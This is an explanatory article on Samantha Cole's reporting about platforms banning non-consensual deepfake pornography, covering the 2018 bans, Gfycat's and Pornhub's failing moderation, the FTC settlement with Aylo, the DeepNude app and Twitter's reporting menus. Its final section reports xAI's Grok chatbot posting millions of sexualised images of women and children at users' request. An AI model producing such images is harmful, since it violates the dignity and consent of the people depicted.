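# Samantha Cole's reporting on platform bans of non-consensual deepfakes

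## How five platforms came to ban deepfakes in early 2018

Samantha Cole is an American technology journalist who writes about sexuality, the adult industry and online culture. In December 2017, she published an article about pornography made with AI face-swapping on Motherboard, the technology site of the media company Vice. She later described it as the first in-depth article on the subject. She has continued to cover the subject, since 2023 at 404 Media, which she founded with three former Motherboard colleagues.

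The chat service Discord, the clip host Gfycat, Pornhub, Twitter and Reddit all banned non-consensual deepfakes between 26 January and 7 February 2018. No statute required them to, so the episode is an early test of platform self-regulation, meaning rules that a company chooses to write and enforce on its own service. How much credit the companies deserve depends a good deal on who asked them about the videos, what they were asked, and when.

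### The technique

A deepfake is an image or video in which machine learning puts a real person's likeness into a scene that never happened. The word came into use through sexual videos made without asking the people whose faces appeared in them. Such videos are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person, real or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In 2018 the platforms called NCII "involuntary" or "nonconsensual" pornography.

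"Deepfakes" was originally the username of a man on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), published on 11 December, described a video in which he had put the actress Gal Gadot's face on a porn performer's body. He had done the same with Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams, Taylor Swift and Aubrey Plaza. He told Cole that he was a programmer interested in machine learning, and that he used free software and pictures from Google image search, stock libraries and YouTube.

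His method was roughly to distort hundreds of pictures of Gadot's face, which he said gave him millions of training examples, and then train a neural network to restore the original face from a distorted picture. The network could draw only Gadot's face, so when he gave it a performer's face from an existing video, it processed that face as another distorted picture and redrew it as Gadot's. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole that a consumer graphics card could do this in hours and an ordinary processor in days. In the results, a box sometimes flickered around Gadot's face, and her mouth did not quite match the words.

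The method required many pictures of the target, so the first victims were famous women. It also required another person's body, which made it unclear how the platforms' rules and the law applied.

Until January 2018, making a deepfake also took some programming skill. Then another Reddit user released FakeApp, a free desktop program that let people make them without coding. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) puts the release in early January, while Cole, writing that June in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, put it in the middle of the month. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* says the app was reportedly downloaded more than 100,000 times. Cole covered it on 24 January, according to Spivak (2019), under a headline announcing that everyone was now making AI-generated fake porn. Within two days, Motherboard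 reported that people were scraping photographs from the social media accounts of women they knew and using web apps to find porn performers who looked like them, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018).

### Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter

Discord acted first, on Friday 26 January, closing a server (a user-created area of the service) called "deepfakes" shortly after Business Insider got in touch. *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos* reports that about 150 people were logged in that day. The server had separate channels for general talk, pictures to train the software on, and finished videos. Its organisers prohibited videos of children and "amateurs", allowing only celebrities and public figures. Discord relied on its existing ban on non-consensual pornography, which a representative said "warrants an instant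 shut down on the servers whenever we identify it". This was reactive moderation, in which a platform removes material only after a user, a target or a journalist reports it. The inquiry came from Business Insider rather than Cole, but her work contributed indirectly, since Business Insider credited Motherboard with the first report on FakeApp.

Gfycat, where many deepfake makers stored their clips, was next to remove them, around 31 January, and users noticed before the press did. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that most clips more than a day old had disappeared, while new ones kept appearing. One user ruled out copyright complaints because the missing clips included some of Japanese idols barely known in the West and botched ones that resembled nobody. This user guessed that someone at Gfycat had gone through the links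 on the forum. Some harmless clips that put Nicolas Cage into films he never made seem to have disappeared too.

The company then confirmed the removals to several outlets in nearly identical words, Motherboard among them, as Trusted Reviews' *Fake celebrity porn banned from its creators' top hosting site* shows. Gfycat had no rule on revenge porn at all. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* found only a long catalogue of forbidden material that ended in "otherwise objectionable", and it was on this catch-all that the company relied. Who first alerted Gfycat remains unclear. Cole wrote a week later that Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub had each acted within hours of learning about the practice, but she did not say who had told them. (Gfycat later tried detection software as well, which Vice's *Gfycat's AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn't Working* judged as its title suggests.)

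Pornhub announced its ban to Motherboard on Tuesday 6 February (date from The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn*, 2018). Its spokesperson said that the terms of service already prohibited nonconsensual content, which included deepfakes and revenge porn. The company promised to remove such content "as soon as we are made aware of it", which is again reactive moderation. Cole later checked whether it had kept that promise. Shortly before the announcement, Pornhub had told Mashable that it was taking down deepfakes when users flagged them, according to Sophos' *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*.

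The link between Cole's questions and a ban is clearest in Twitter's case. In Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*, which the order of events dates to 6 February, she recounts asking the company that same day about an account called @mydeepfakes. Twitter suspended it within hours. A spokesperson then told her that the company would suspend the original posters of such material and any account dedicated to it, and pointed her to an existing policy against intimate images of people "produced or distributed without their consent". Twitter allowed pornography if the poster marked it as sensitive, so lack of consent was its only ground for a ban, and the word "produced" meant the policy could cover fabricated videos.

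So four companies had banned deepfakes in eleven days without writing any new policy. They had always had the power to remove these videos, but didn't use it until reporters or users told them about the videos or gave them a reason to care.

### Reddit

Reddit was the harder case, because the community was based there. Accounts differ on when the main forum, r/deepfakes, began. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates it to 2 November 2017, as does Know Your Meme's *Deepfakes*. According to Motherboard, the user "deepfakes" first posted in an older forum, r/CelebFakes, and his fans created r/deepfakes in the weeks after the December article. If Motherboard's dating is right, its own coverage may have helped the forum grow.

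The subreddit had 15,000 members on 25 January 2018, according to The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018). It had more than 70,000 about eleven days later and close to 90,000 on 7 February. Hern (2018), in *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community*, rounded this up to almost 100,000. Based on the 90,000 figure, membership grew about sixfold in thirteen days.

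Reddit said nothing for nearly all of that time. Motherboard first asked for comment around 25 January and sent six emails over the next eleven days. When Twitter acted, Reddit had not replied for twelve days. Business Insider and Gizmodo got no reply either. Cole noted that Reddit's co-founder Steve Huffman had meanwhile praised the company's safety teams, in his annual address to users, for "catching issues before they become issues".

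Reddit had already prohibited "involuntary pornography" since 10 March 2015, partly in response to the theft and mass posting of celebrities' nude photographs the year before, as Swinburne University's *Reddit tackles 'revenge porn' and celebrity nudes* (2015) explains. Some members of r/deepfakes thought they were safe because the videos were hosted on Gfycat and other sites, with only the links on Reddit. But the original rule also covered links. Sophos' *Reddit bans "Involuntary Porn"* (2015) quotes it as applying to images "posted or linked to on reddit without your permission".

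On Wednesday 7 February, at about one in the afternoon Eastern time, Reddit closed the forum. (DW gives the day as Thursday, but Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Bans AI-Created 'Deepfakes' Pornography Videos* (2018) reported the ban on Wednesday.) An administrator posted separate rules on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors, which a single policy had previously covered. *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content* (Loveridge, 2018) reported that the rule on minors extended to fantasy material such as anime and applied even without nudity.

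Reddit made a small change to the other rule. The earlier wording, which Gizmodo had quoted a few days before, prohibited sexual images "taken or posted without their permission". A user could argue that this did not cover a deepfake of Gal Gadot, because the original footage was of another performer, who had quite possibly agreed to be filmed. The new text covered images "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked". The words "created" and "faked" made that argument untenable, and "apparently" presumably meant that moderators did not have to prove that consent was missing. Reddit was the only one of the five companies to rewrite its policy, and it did so by amending a rule that was almost three years old.

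Reddit's new wording also covered fakes made without AI. The site shut r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, whose members had for years used ordinary photo-editing software to paste the faces of actresses and YouTube stars onto porn performers. Both forums had stayed open the whole time the 2015 rule was in force. Reddit left up r/FakeApp, r/SFWdeepfakes and r/videofakes, pornography-free offshoots of the banned forum where people who used the software could still meet and talk about it.

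In its statement to Motherboard, Reddit spoke only of being a "welcoming, open platform" and did not explain why it acted that day. Citi Newsroom wrote of growing pressure after the bans elsewhere, and a Reddit user quoted by DW thought it obvious that the company had begun enforcing its rules because of the attention, not out of conviction. Vice has since written that Cole broke the news and Reddit "eventually" closed the forum, which is the correct sequence but does not establish that her reporting caused the closure. The timing supports the user's explanation, since the rule was old and the emails had gone unanswered for almost two weeks, but the ban came a day after Pornhub's and Twitter's bans had left Reddit as the conspicuous exception. Nobody from inside the company has confirmed that explanation in any of this coverage.

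Enforcement would now rely on user reports, and users immediately complained that it was hard to find where to file one. According to Loveridge, they had to select "Message the Admins", then "Something Else", then "Content breaks Reddit Rules", then one of two further options, and finally a link to send a message.

On the day Reddit closed the subreddit, Cole wrote in Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) that the closure had removed deepfake makers' main gathering place but would "not make this practice disappear from the web". The tools were still easy to find, and the makers had already set up elsewhere, some in new Discord channels.

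### What a target could do

Around 5 February, a day or two before the last three bans, Vice published Cole's *Targets of Fake Porn Are at the Mercy of Big Platforms*, which covers the same events from the perspective of the women in the videos. It draws mainly on Ana Kasparian, a host on the online news show *The Young Turks*. Kasparian had first found her face edited into a pornographic picture eight years earlier. More followed, and some people used them to try to blackmail her. Then someone posted a deepfake of her on r/deepfakes. Her job made her an easy target because the method needs clear footage of a face from many angles, and many hours of footage of her were online. When she had asked websites to remove the earlier pictures, they had been slow or had not answered. "You feel helpless," she told Cole. She had also come to think that fighting back encouraged her harassers, and had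 decided not to care. Cole added that other victims would not all feel the same.

Cole gathered little practical advice. Parker Higgins of the Freedom of the Press Foundation said the only sure protection was to keep one's pictures away from other people, and that it was too late for most people to do so. Carrie Goldberg, a Brooklyn lawyer who represents victims of online harassment, told targets to act within hours by saving the evidence, calling a lawyer and the police, and then going through each site's removal procedure. Cole called it "deeply unfair" that this work falls on the victim.

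The courts offered little more help. A target might sue the maker for defamation, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, or for "false light", a privacy claim against someone who presents a person misleadingly. But intent to harm is hard to prove, and a maker could claim that a video posted without comment was creative work. Thirty-four states and the District of Columbia had laws against nonconsensual pornography, according to *"Deepfakes" Technology and Pornography Laws*, on the website of a University of North Carolina law journal, but it was uncertain whether those laws covered deepfakes. Copyright was more promising, but probably not for the woman whose face was used. Charles Duan of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Motherboard that the studio whose footage a deepfake maker had reused could demand the video's removal.

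Suing the platform was close to hopeless because Section 230, a 1996 provision, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A memo by Battaglia, a law student, quotes both halves of the provision. Under the first, no court may treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of something that another person supplied. The second protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers it obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A company therefore ran little legal risk whether it left a deepfake up or took it down. Discord could close a server in an afternoon without consulting a court, and Reddit could ignore six emails without legal consequences. Platforms had almost no legal obligations here, and in Cole's summary they "choose to cover their own legal obligations and not much more".

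Goldberg wanted that changed. She told Cole that websites did not deserve such special treatment, and that one whose business accommodates people out to humiliate others should be held responsible. The argument against a new law is that it would restrict more than the pornography. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, regards Section 230 as one of the most important protections for speech online, and Cole herself warned that many of the revenge-porn bills then proposed were so broad that they would reach far beyond their purpose. Deepfakes made such laws even harder to draft. Stanford CIS's *Reddit bans 'deepfakes,' pornography using the faces of celebrities* quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who saw "all sorts of First Amendment problems because it's not their real body". A statute that protects people from exposure does not obviously apply when the body shown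 is not theirs. A statute against faked footage in general would apply, but it would also cover the clips then circulating that put Donald Trump's face on Hillary Clinton's head.

The objection has force against a badly drafted statute but not against the five bans, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Cole took a position between the two camps. She favoured comprehensive laws, but only after long consultation, which she thought had not begun. There was no federal duty to remove such images for another seven years, until Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the spring of 2025. NPR (2025) reported that the act penalises people who publish intimate images without consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires the websites that host them to set up a process through which victims can have them removed.

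## Gfycat and Pornhub: banned videos that stayed online

When Gfycat started deleting deepfakes in January 2018, it told Motherboard that it was not technically detecting them. Like the other four companies, it relied on user reports and keywords. Within a few weeks it announced a plan for proactive detection, in which software or staff look for banned material before anyone reports it. Cole described the plan that February in Vice's *AI-Moderators Fighting AI-Generated Porn Is the Harbinger of the Fake News Apocalypse* and considered it the most promising response so far. Pornhub had nothing comparable. Cole later checked both sites again and found deepfakes on each.

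### Gfycat's two tools

Gfycat had built both tools for other purposes. Project Maru tagged celebrities and influencers in clips by recognising their faces. Project Angora searched the web for a higher-resolution version of the clip a user was uploading.

Maru checked new clips first and flagged any with a face that nearly matched a known one, as a deepfake of Gal Gadot would. If Maru's result was uncertain, Angora searched for the clip's source footage, as it already did to improve picture quality, and compared the two faces. If the upload showed Gadot and the source showed a porn performer, somebody had altered the upload, and Gfycat would in theory reject it. A human reviewer made the final decision on each flagged clip, according to Hathaway in *The desperate race to stop fake celebrity porn*, and the company then used that decision as further training data.

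The method suits celebrities because it depends on material that is already public. Maru can detect that a face is slightly wrong only if it has plenty of pictures of the real one. If a man made a deepfake from photographs on his former girlfriend's private Facebook page, the software would have nothing online to compare it with and would class it as an original. (Angora might still have found the source footage, since the body in a deepfake usually came from a professional porn video, but Cole's account doesn't consider this.) A Gfycat spokesperson admitted the limitation, telling Cole, "We assume that people are only creating deepfakes from popular or famous sources." That assumption was already out of date, because Motherboard had reported in January that people were collecting photographs of women they knew.

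### Cole's check

About half a year after the ban, Cole looked for some of the best-known celebrity deepfakes at the addresses where Motherboard had first found them in December 2017. The early Gadot video was gone, or someone had re-uploaded it under another name. Others were still there, including videos of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams and Taylor Swift, she reported in Vice. Gfycat asked for the links and removed the videos after she sent them. She also uploaded a new file of one of the same videos, and it was still up several hours later.

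Gfycat explained that the old videos predated its ban and that it had missed them. It relied on users to report anything older than its detection software. It had more than 40 million such items, and scanning them all would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which the spokesperson called very costly for a startup. If that means between $200,000 and $1 million, each item would cost 0.5 to 2.5 cents to scan, though the total may still have been a lot for a small company. But Gfycat had little need to scan everything, because deepfakes of this kind only appeared in late 2017, so nearly all the suspect clips must have dated from the few months before the software was introduced.

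The backlog doesn't explain the fresh upload. Cole's file arrived after Gfycat had introduced its software, so it should have gone through the new checks. It showed a celebrity, the case the tools were meant for, and it was a copy of a video that Gfycat had every reason to recognise. Maru may have flagged it and left it waiting for a human reviewer, in which case the fault lay in staffing rather than software, but anyone could watch it in the meantime.

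Cole's test was small. She named videos of three women and uploaded one file, and she chose the videos because she already knew where they were. Her results are therefore compatible with Gfycat catching most new deepfakes or very few, and the replies she quotes include no removal rate. The results do show that the system could fail in an easy case, and that a reporter with a list of links could find videos the company had missed for months. Cole concluded that the software might just need more time, but that it was far from perfect.

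### Pornhub's keyword block

Pornhub told Hathaway in February 2018 that it used no AI against deepfakes. It blocked keywords and relied on users and its own moderators to flag videos. People shown on the site without their consent could fill in a removal form. It seemed to Hathaway that the announcement and the flagging had been enough to discourage uploaders.

That was too optimistic. In April, about ten weeks after the ban, Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed News found more than 70 deepfake videos by searching for "deepfake" from Pornhub's homepage. The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban 'deepfakes' videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) quotes Warzel's count and adds that Pornhub had stopped returning results for "deepfakes" but still returned them for the singular and the two-word spelling. Around the middle of the year, Cole wrote in the article about her Gfycat check that there were still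 "tons of deepfake videos easily accessible on Pornhub".

Unlike Cole's remark, which is an impression, Warzel's figure is a count. It is probably low, because a search for "deepfake" finds only videos labelled as deepfakes. Keyword blocking also misses unlabelled videos, and it can make a site look cleaner than it is because it hides videos from search without deleting them.

The evidence from the next two years concerns porn sites in general. HuffPost reported in 2019 that major porn sites were full of deepfakes despite their promises, and that MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, had not answered repeated questions about its policy. By then the targets included women with only a few public photographs. In 2020 the detection company Sensity estimated that people were uploading up to 1,000 deepfakes a month to leading porn sites, according to InsideHook. Sensity's chief executive, Giorgio Patrini,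 did not expect the sites to act until they had "a strong reason" to.

Sensity's figure of 1,000 deepfakes covers several sites, not just Pornhub. Pornhub users uploaded about 6.83 million videos in 2019, or some 570,000 a month. Even if all 1,000 deepfakes had gone to Pornhub, they would have made up fewer than one in 500 uploads, so moderators were unlikely to come across them by chance.

Pornhub did have software to stop people from re-uploading videos it had already removed. The software used fingerprinting, which reduces a video to a compact digital signature and compares it with a database of signatures from banned videos. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a MindGeek executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee that software checked each upload first and blocked any match, and human moderators then watched the rest. When MindGeek found an infringing video, it added the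 video's fingerprint to the database.

According to a later summary in Input, Motherboard investigated the fingerprinting system in February 2020 and found that people could get past it by editing a video. Fingerprinting also can't catch a new deepfake, because somebody has to find the video before there is a fingerprint to compare. If edited copies get through too, the woman in the video has to keep searching for them after the site has agreed to take it down.

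### The removal of December 2020

Until the end of 2020, anyone could open a free Pornhub account and post a video without proving who they were. *‘He used Pornhub as the gun’* (Kenner, 2026), an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how this allowed a man to post videos and photographs of his former girlfriend, Tina, more than 100 times in 2019. The videos were real, and she said he had coerced her into making them. He posted from accounts in her name and included her address, phone number and employer.

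The change came within ten days, for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. On 4 December 2020, the New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about victims of child sexual abuse whose videos were on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard opened investigations the following Monday. On Tuesday, Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading and ended most downloads, but both card companies still stopped processing payments for the site on Thursday. From the evening of Sunday 13 December, Pornhub suspended every existing video that did not come from a content partner or a member of its programme for paid performers.

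Vice's *Pornhub Just Purged All Unverified Content From the Platform* reported that the video count in the site's search bar fell from about 13.5 million on Sunday to 4.7 million on Monday morning. By the afternoon it was 2.9 million, and a Pornhub representative told BuzzFeed News that the process was complete. Pornhub had removed about 10.6 million videos, or 79 per cent of the total. It removed most of them because their uploaders were unverified, and many were jokes, memes and pirated films rather than pornography. Kenner, citing a later government complaint, says the company removed just over 347,000 videos as nonconsensual in all of 2020.

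The new rule, uploader verification, required people to prove their identity before posting. At first, they did this with a selfie in which they held a sheet of paper showing their username and the site's name. Cole supported the change. Making it harder to upload anything was "absolutely a safer move for the platform and for people on it", she told Brand (2020) in *‘It definitely shuts down a lot of those avenues for abuse.’*, a radio interview the day after the removal. She thought the restriction on downloads also mattered, because videos spread through schools and reached people's families as copies. Performers, whose work other users had been stealing and re-uploading, also stood to gain and had been asking Pornhub for such a rule for years.

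Verification, however, identifies the person who posts a video, who may not be the person in it. Pornhub had promoted Girls Do Porn as an official content partner while 22 women were suing the company for fraud, and it removed the channel only after federal prosecutors charged the owners with sex trafficking. Similarly, a deepfake maker could pass an identity check without the consent of the woman whose face he used, though having to give up his anonymity probably deters many people.

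Nobody seems to have counted how many deepfakes disappeared in the removal. The nearest evidence is in Thompson's *What content did Pornhub remove?*. Nearly two years after the removal, Thompson used a script to check which videos from a list of 218,000 posted on Pornhub from 2008 to 2018 were still there. Of the whole list, 56 per cent had gone, compared with about 86 per cent of the videos tagged "Celebrity". We would expect this difference if the removal had cleared out many early deepfakes. But the tag also covers leaked and pirated clips, among other material, and the list ends in the first full year of deepfakes.

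Cole was less happy about the card companies' decisions. She expected Pornhub to survive, but not necessarily the performers who relied on it, "the ones who are keeping the site alive". Some performers told BuzzFeed News that the decisions had halved their income. One told Dazed that Pornhub had also removed videos that complied with its rules, with the loss of more than 20 million views, and that blocking payments did nothing for victims.

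Some researchers share these doubts. MacDonald (2023), in *The Algorithmic Moderation of Sexual Expression*, argues that financial firms judge risk by public relations rather than by harm. In 2021 the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received about 25.5 million reports concerning Facebook and Instagram and 9,029 concerning Pornhub, yet no card company cut off Facebook. A site that searches less thoroughly will also report less, which weakens the comparison. Stanford FSI's *Online Consent Moderation* recommends that payment firms use their power to demand better safeguards, because shutting down sites like Pornhub is unlikely to reduce the spread of non-consensual intimate images.

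Events at Pornhub fit that recommendation fairly well. The site had banned NCII on paper for years, but it introduced uploader verification the day after Visa and Mastercard opened their investigations. The card companies had given it the strong reason to act that Patrini thought was missing.

### The federal settlement

On 3 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and the state of Utah filed a complaint and a proposed settlement against Aylo (called MindGeek until 2023). They alleged that the company had deceived users by claiming to prohibit child sexual abuse material and NCII while doing little to block tens of thousands of videos and photographs containing them. The complaint isn't specifically about deepfakes, but it describes the internal workings of the moderation system that the 2018 ban depended on.

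Pornhub had promised in 2018 to remove deepfakes as soon as it knew about them. According to the FTC (2025), the company did not review a video flagged as abusive or nonconsensual until it had 16 flags. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, adds that over eight years this left more than 700,000 Pornhub videos with up to 15 flags each unreviewed. When the company looked at 70,000 of them, it removed 30 per cent as child sexual abuse material. If the threshold applied in 2018, as the eight-year backlog suggests, 15 people could have flagged a deepfake without anyone at Pornhub looking at it, so reactive moderation could hardly have worked.

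According to the FTC, the other safeguards were also weak. The fingerprinting did not work effectively for four years. Users re-uploaded hundreds of videos that the company had already identified as child sexual abuse material, and these stayed up for months. This is consistent with what Motherboard found in 2020. Moderators reviewed more than 2,000 videos and photographs in an eight-hour shift and watched an average of 39 seconds of each video. Banned users could return with a new email address and username.

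The FTC also alleged that Aylo began auditing its sites in 2020 only because card processors were threatening to fine it or stop processing its payments and the press had started reporting on the problem. This supports the case for payment pressure, but Ferguson also describes its limits. One audit identified 35 channels that hosted and advertised abusive or nonconsensual material. The company suspended channels to avoid fines, restored most of them once the threat had passed, and permanently banned only five.

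No court has tested these allegations. Aylo settled without admitting wrongdoing, and 404 Media's *Pornhub Will Pay $5 Million Over Allegations of Hosting Child Sexual Abuse* notes that the complaint deals mostly with material from before 2020. It also cites videos by their titles without establishing whether they showed real assaults or adults acting out a scene.

The proposed order sets a $15 million penalty, but Aylo has to pay only $5 million, to Utah, and the rest is suspended. The order would also legally require much of what had been voluntary. Aylo must review all user uploads before publication and verify that everyone shown is an adult who consented to both the making and the release of the video. It must take down older videos until it has done the same for them. That is stricter than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives a platform 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request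 from the person shown or a representative. Aylo said that every substantive requirement in the order was already "in place or in progress", and 404 Media confirms that Pornhub had required proof of consent from everyone in a video since 2024.

On paper, requiring everyone's consent closes a gap in uploader verification, because a deepfake maker would have to provide consent from the woman whose face he used as well as from the performer. The order's definition of content includes computer-generated images, so it appears to cover deepfakes. However, the order defines nonconsensual material as content in which a person "is engaged in" sexual conduct without consenting. A lawyer could argue that the target of a deepfake never engaged in sexual conduct, much as users could argue in 2018 that nobody had "taken" a picture of her.

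Identity checks carry a risk for performers, who must hand over passports and other documents. The FTC alleged that Aylo kept such data indefinitely, without encryption or a firewall, after telling performers that it was secure. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn warned that the settlement also endangers prosecutions for child sexual abuse material. These cases often begin with files that a company found by voluntarily searching its own servers, but a search ordered by the government may require a warrant. If courts accept that argument, requiring companies to search for this material could make it harder to convict the people who post it.

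Private lawsuits have since cost Aylo far more than the FTC did. The companies behind Pornhub agreed to pay $120 million to survivors of child sex trafficking and abuse who had brought class actions in California and Alabama. *Pornhub is attempting to legally censor reporting about its child pornography problems* (Poulson, 2026) dates the agreement to August 2026. The companies also promised extensive policy changes, according to Law360's *Pornhub To Pay $120M To End Child Abuse Content Cases*. A federal judge in California has given the deal preliminary approval, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

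On 29 October 2026 Aylo asked the court in Alabama to stop Kenner and ICIJ from publishing anything drawn from exhibits in that case. An apparent clerical error had left the exhibits publicly available for almost eight months. ICIJ opposed the request as censorship before publication. Kenner's investigation, which draws on court filings, appeared on 16 November. Kenner credits Aylo with many changes since 2020, including uploader verification, but finds in the company's own reports that people are still publishing potentially abusive material on Pornhub.

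## Discord and Twitter: removal after someone complains

Gfycat and Pornhub had software that checked at least some uploads. But in the cases Cole covered at Discord and Twitter, the companies acted only after someone complained, and it mattered a good deal who complained.

### DeepNude on Discord

On 26 June 2019, Cole reported on DeepNude, an early "nudify" app that turned a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. A programmer who called himself Alberto had begun selling it on his website for $50. Unlike the face-swapping software of 2017, DeepNude needed only one photograph, so almost any woman could become a target.

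Alberto took the site down the next day. He also announced that further use of the program would breach its terms, but it ran offline and he could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. One version soon went on sale on a Discord server. According to Vice's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude*, the server offered a download link and instructions for paying $20 in Amazon gift cards or Bitcoin. It also displayed several fabricated nudes of women, and members discussed how this version improved on the original. The sellers advertised the server through a Twitter account devoted to bringing the app back.

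Discord closed the server on a Monday morning. Its spokesperson told Motherboard that non-consensual pornography "warrants an instant shut down on the servers", the same phrase a representative had used in January 2018 about the deepfakes server. Both statements included the words "whenever we identify it", and neither committed Discord to looking for such material. Vice does not say who alerted Discord to this server. The Twitter account announced that the organisers would set up a new website.

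Discord's guidelines prohibited promoting sexual content without the subject's consent, and the sample images clearly broke that rule. A server that distributed only the program would presumably have been a harder case. Reddit had left r/FakeApp open in 2018 for much the same reason.

Discord's current policy, *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, lists AI deepfakes among the material it prohibits. It tells users who find themselves in a server that shares such images to report it and leave, and says that Discord "will remove reported instances of this content". Discord may also search for some of this material, but the policy promises targets only that it will be removed after a report.

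### Whether the coverage helped the app

Some readers thought Cole's article had made things worse. Kelly Ellis, a software engineer, suggested that it had made an obscure, harmful app go viral. So many people visited DeepNude's homepage after publication that it went down for a time. Motherboard had also illustrated the story with five partly censored DeepNude images of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Gal Gadot. The Wire's *Fake Nudes Could Become a Big Problem*, which first appeared in Slate, argued that the pictures victimised the women in them and that a description would have been enough. Motherboard's editors removed the images the following afternoon and wrote in an apology that they "could do harm to the real people in them".

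Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon turned these complaints into advice for other journalists in their Columbia Journalism Review essay *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019). They recommended leaving out samples of what a tool produces and concentrating on the people it harms, because articles that dwell on the programmer can sound like advertisements. They also wanted reporters to link sparingly and sometimes to delay a story. Their example of good practice came from Motherboard itself, where reporter Joseph Cox waited until the code-sharing site GitHub had removed copies of DeepNude before he wrote about the removal, so that readers could not download them.

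Cole replied by email that deciding what is newsworthy, and what is attention-seeking or too small to cover, "is something we do all day, every day". Her reply addresses Ellis's question about whether the app deserved an article, but not the criticism of the pictures, which Motherboard had already conceded. Bateyko and McCammon themselves thought such stories were worth telling.

Ellis's objection is harder to settle. The article brought visitors to DeepNude, some of whom may have downloaded the copies that circulated afterwards. But Alberto was already advertising the app, and he withdrew it within a day of the article. Without the coverage, he might have sold fewer copies a day for much longer.

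### The cosplayers' reports to Twitter

In February 2018, Twitter suspended a deepfake account within hours of a question from Cole. Around 2022, she wrote about Twitter again in a Vice report on Maridah, a cosplayer (someone who dresses up as fictional characters) with a large following. For ten years, people had been editing Maridah's face onto pornographic pictures. Maridah worried that employers would see them and not realise they were fake.

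The latest pictures came from a Twitter account with 1,452 followers that specialised in popular cosplayers. Its captions presented the images as photographs taken at conventions or copied from the women's Snapchat accounts. Maridah discovered the account when it followed her. She reported it and urged others to do the same. Several of them posted screenshots of Twitter's response that the account had broken no rules. Motherboard then asked Twitter for comment. Twitter did not reply, but the account disappeared.

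The images were edited photographs, not clearly made with AI, so Twitter could not blame the mistake on a new technology. Its policy also covered exactly what the account posted. It prohibited images that "superimpose or otherwise digitally manipulate an individual's face onto another person's nude body".

Cole went through the reporting menu to see where such a complaint would end up. The first screen asked whether the tweet was uninteresting, abusive or harmful, spam, misleading, or a sign that someone might harm themselves. "Abusive or harmful" led to a second list:

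- disrespectful or offensive
- private information
- targeted harassment
- hatred against a protected group
- threats of violence
- encouragement of self-harm

Twitter's list of reporting options did not include non-consensual pornography. If a user chose "disrespectful or offensive," Twitter apologized that they had seen something unpleasant and offered a button to block or mute the account. Cole inferred that such a report never reached Twitter's safety staff. Maridah thought "targeted harassment" was the best option, but believed an automated system rejected those reports unless the post contained a threat or a slur.

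Her theory about automation is a guess, though it would explain why several people got the same wrong answer. Motherboard's inquiry presumably went to a press office, where a person could check the account against the policy.

### Grok

By the end of 2025, Twitter was called X and belonged to Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, had a public account on X, where it altered photographs at users' request and posted the results. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. Many were responses to requests to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children.

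Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published two estimates of the scale. For its own estimate, the New York Times ran 525,000 of the images, from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models, one to identify women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

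The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classified about 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies a total of just over three million sexualised images. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. A third study, by AI Forensics, started from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of images, according to Computer Weekly.

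CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. A picture could also meet CCDH's definition without meeting a legal one, so the estimate is not a count of illegal images. As Conger and colleagues describe them, neither of the two main estimates involved checking whether the people shown were real or had consented.

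Even the lower estimate is very large compared with earlier deepfake sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the rate the New York Times estimated, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women in a little over five hours, though a still picture takes far less work than a video.

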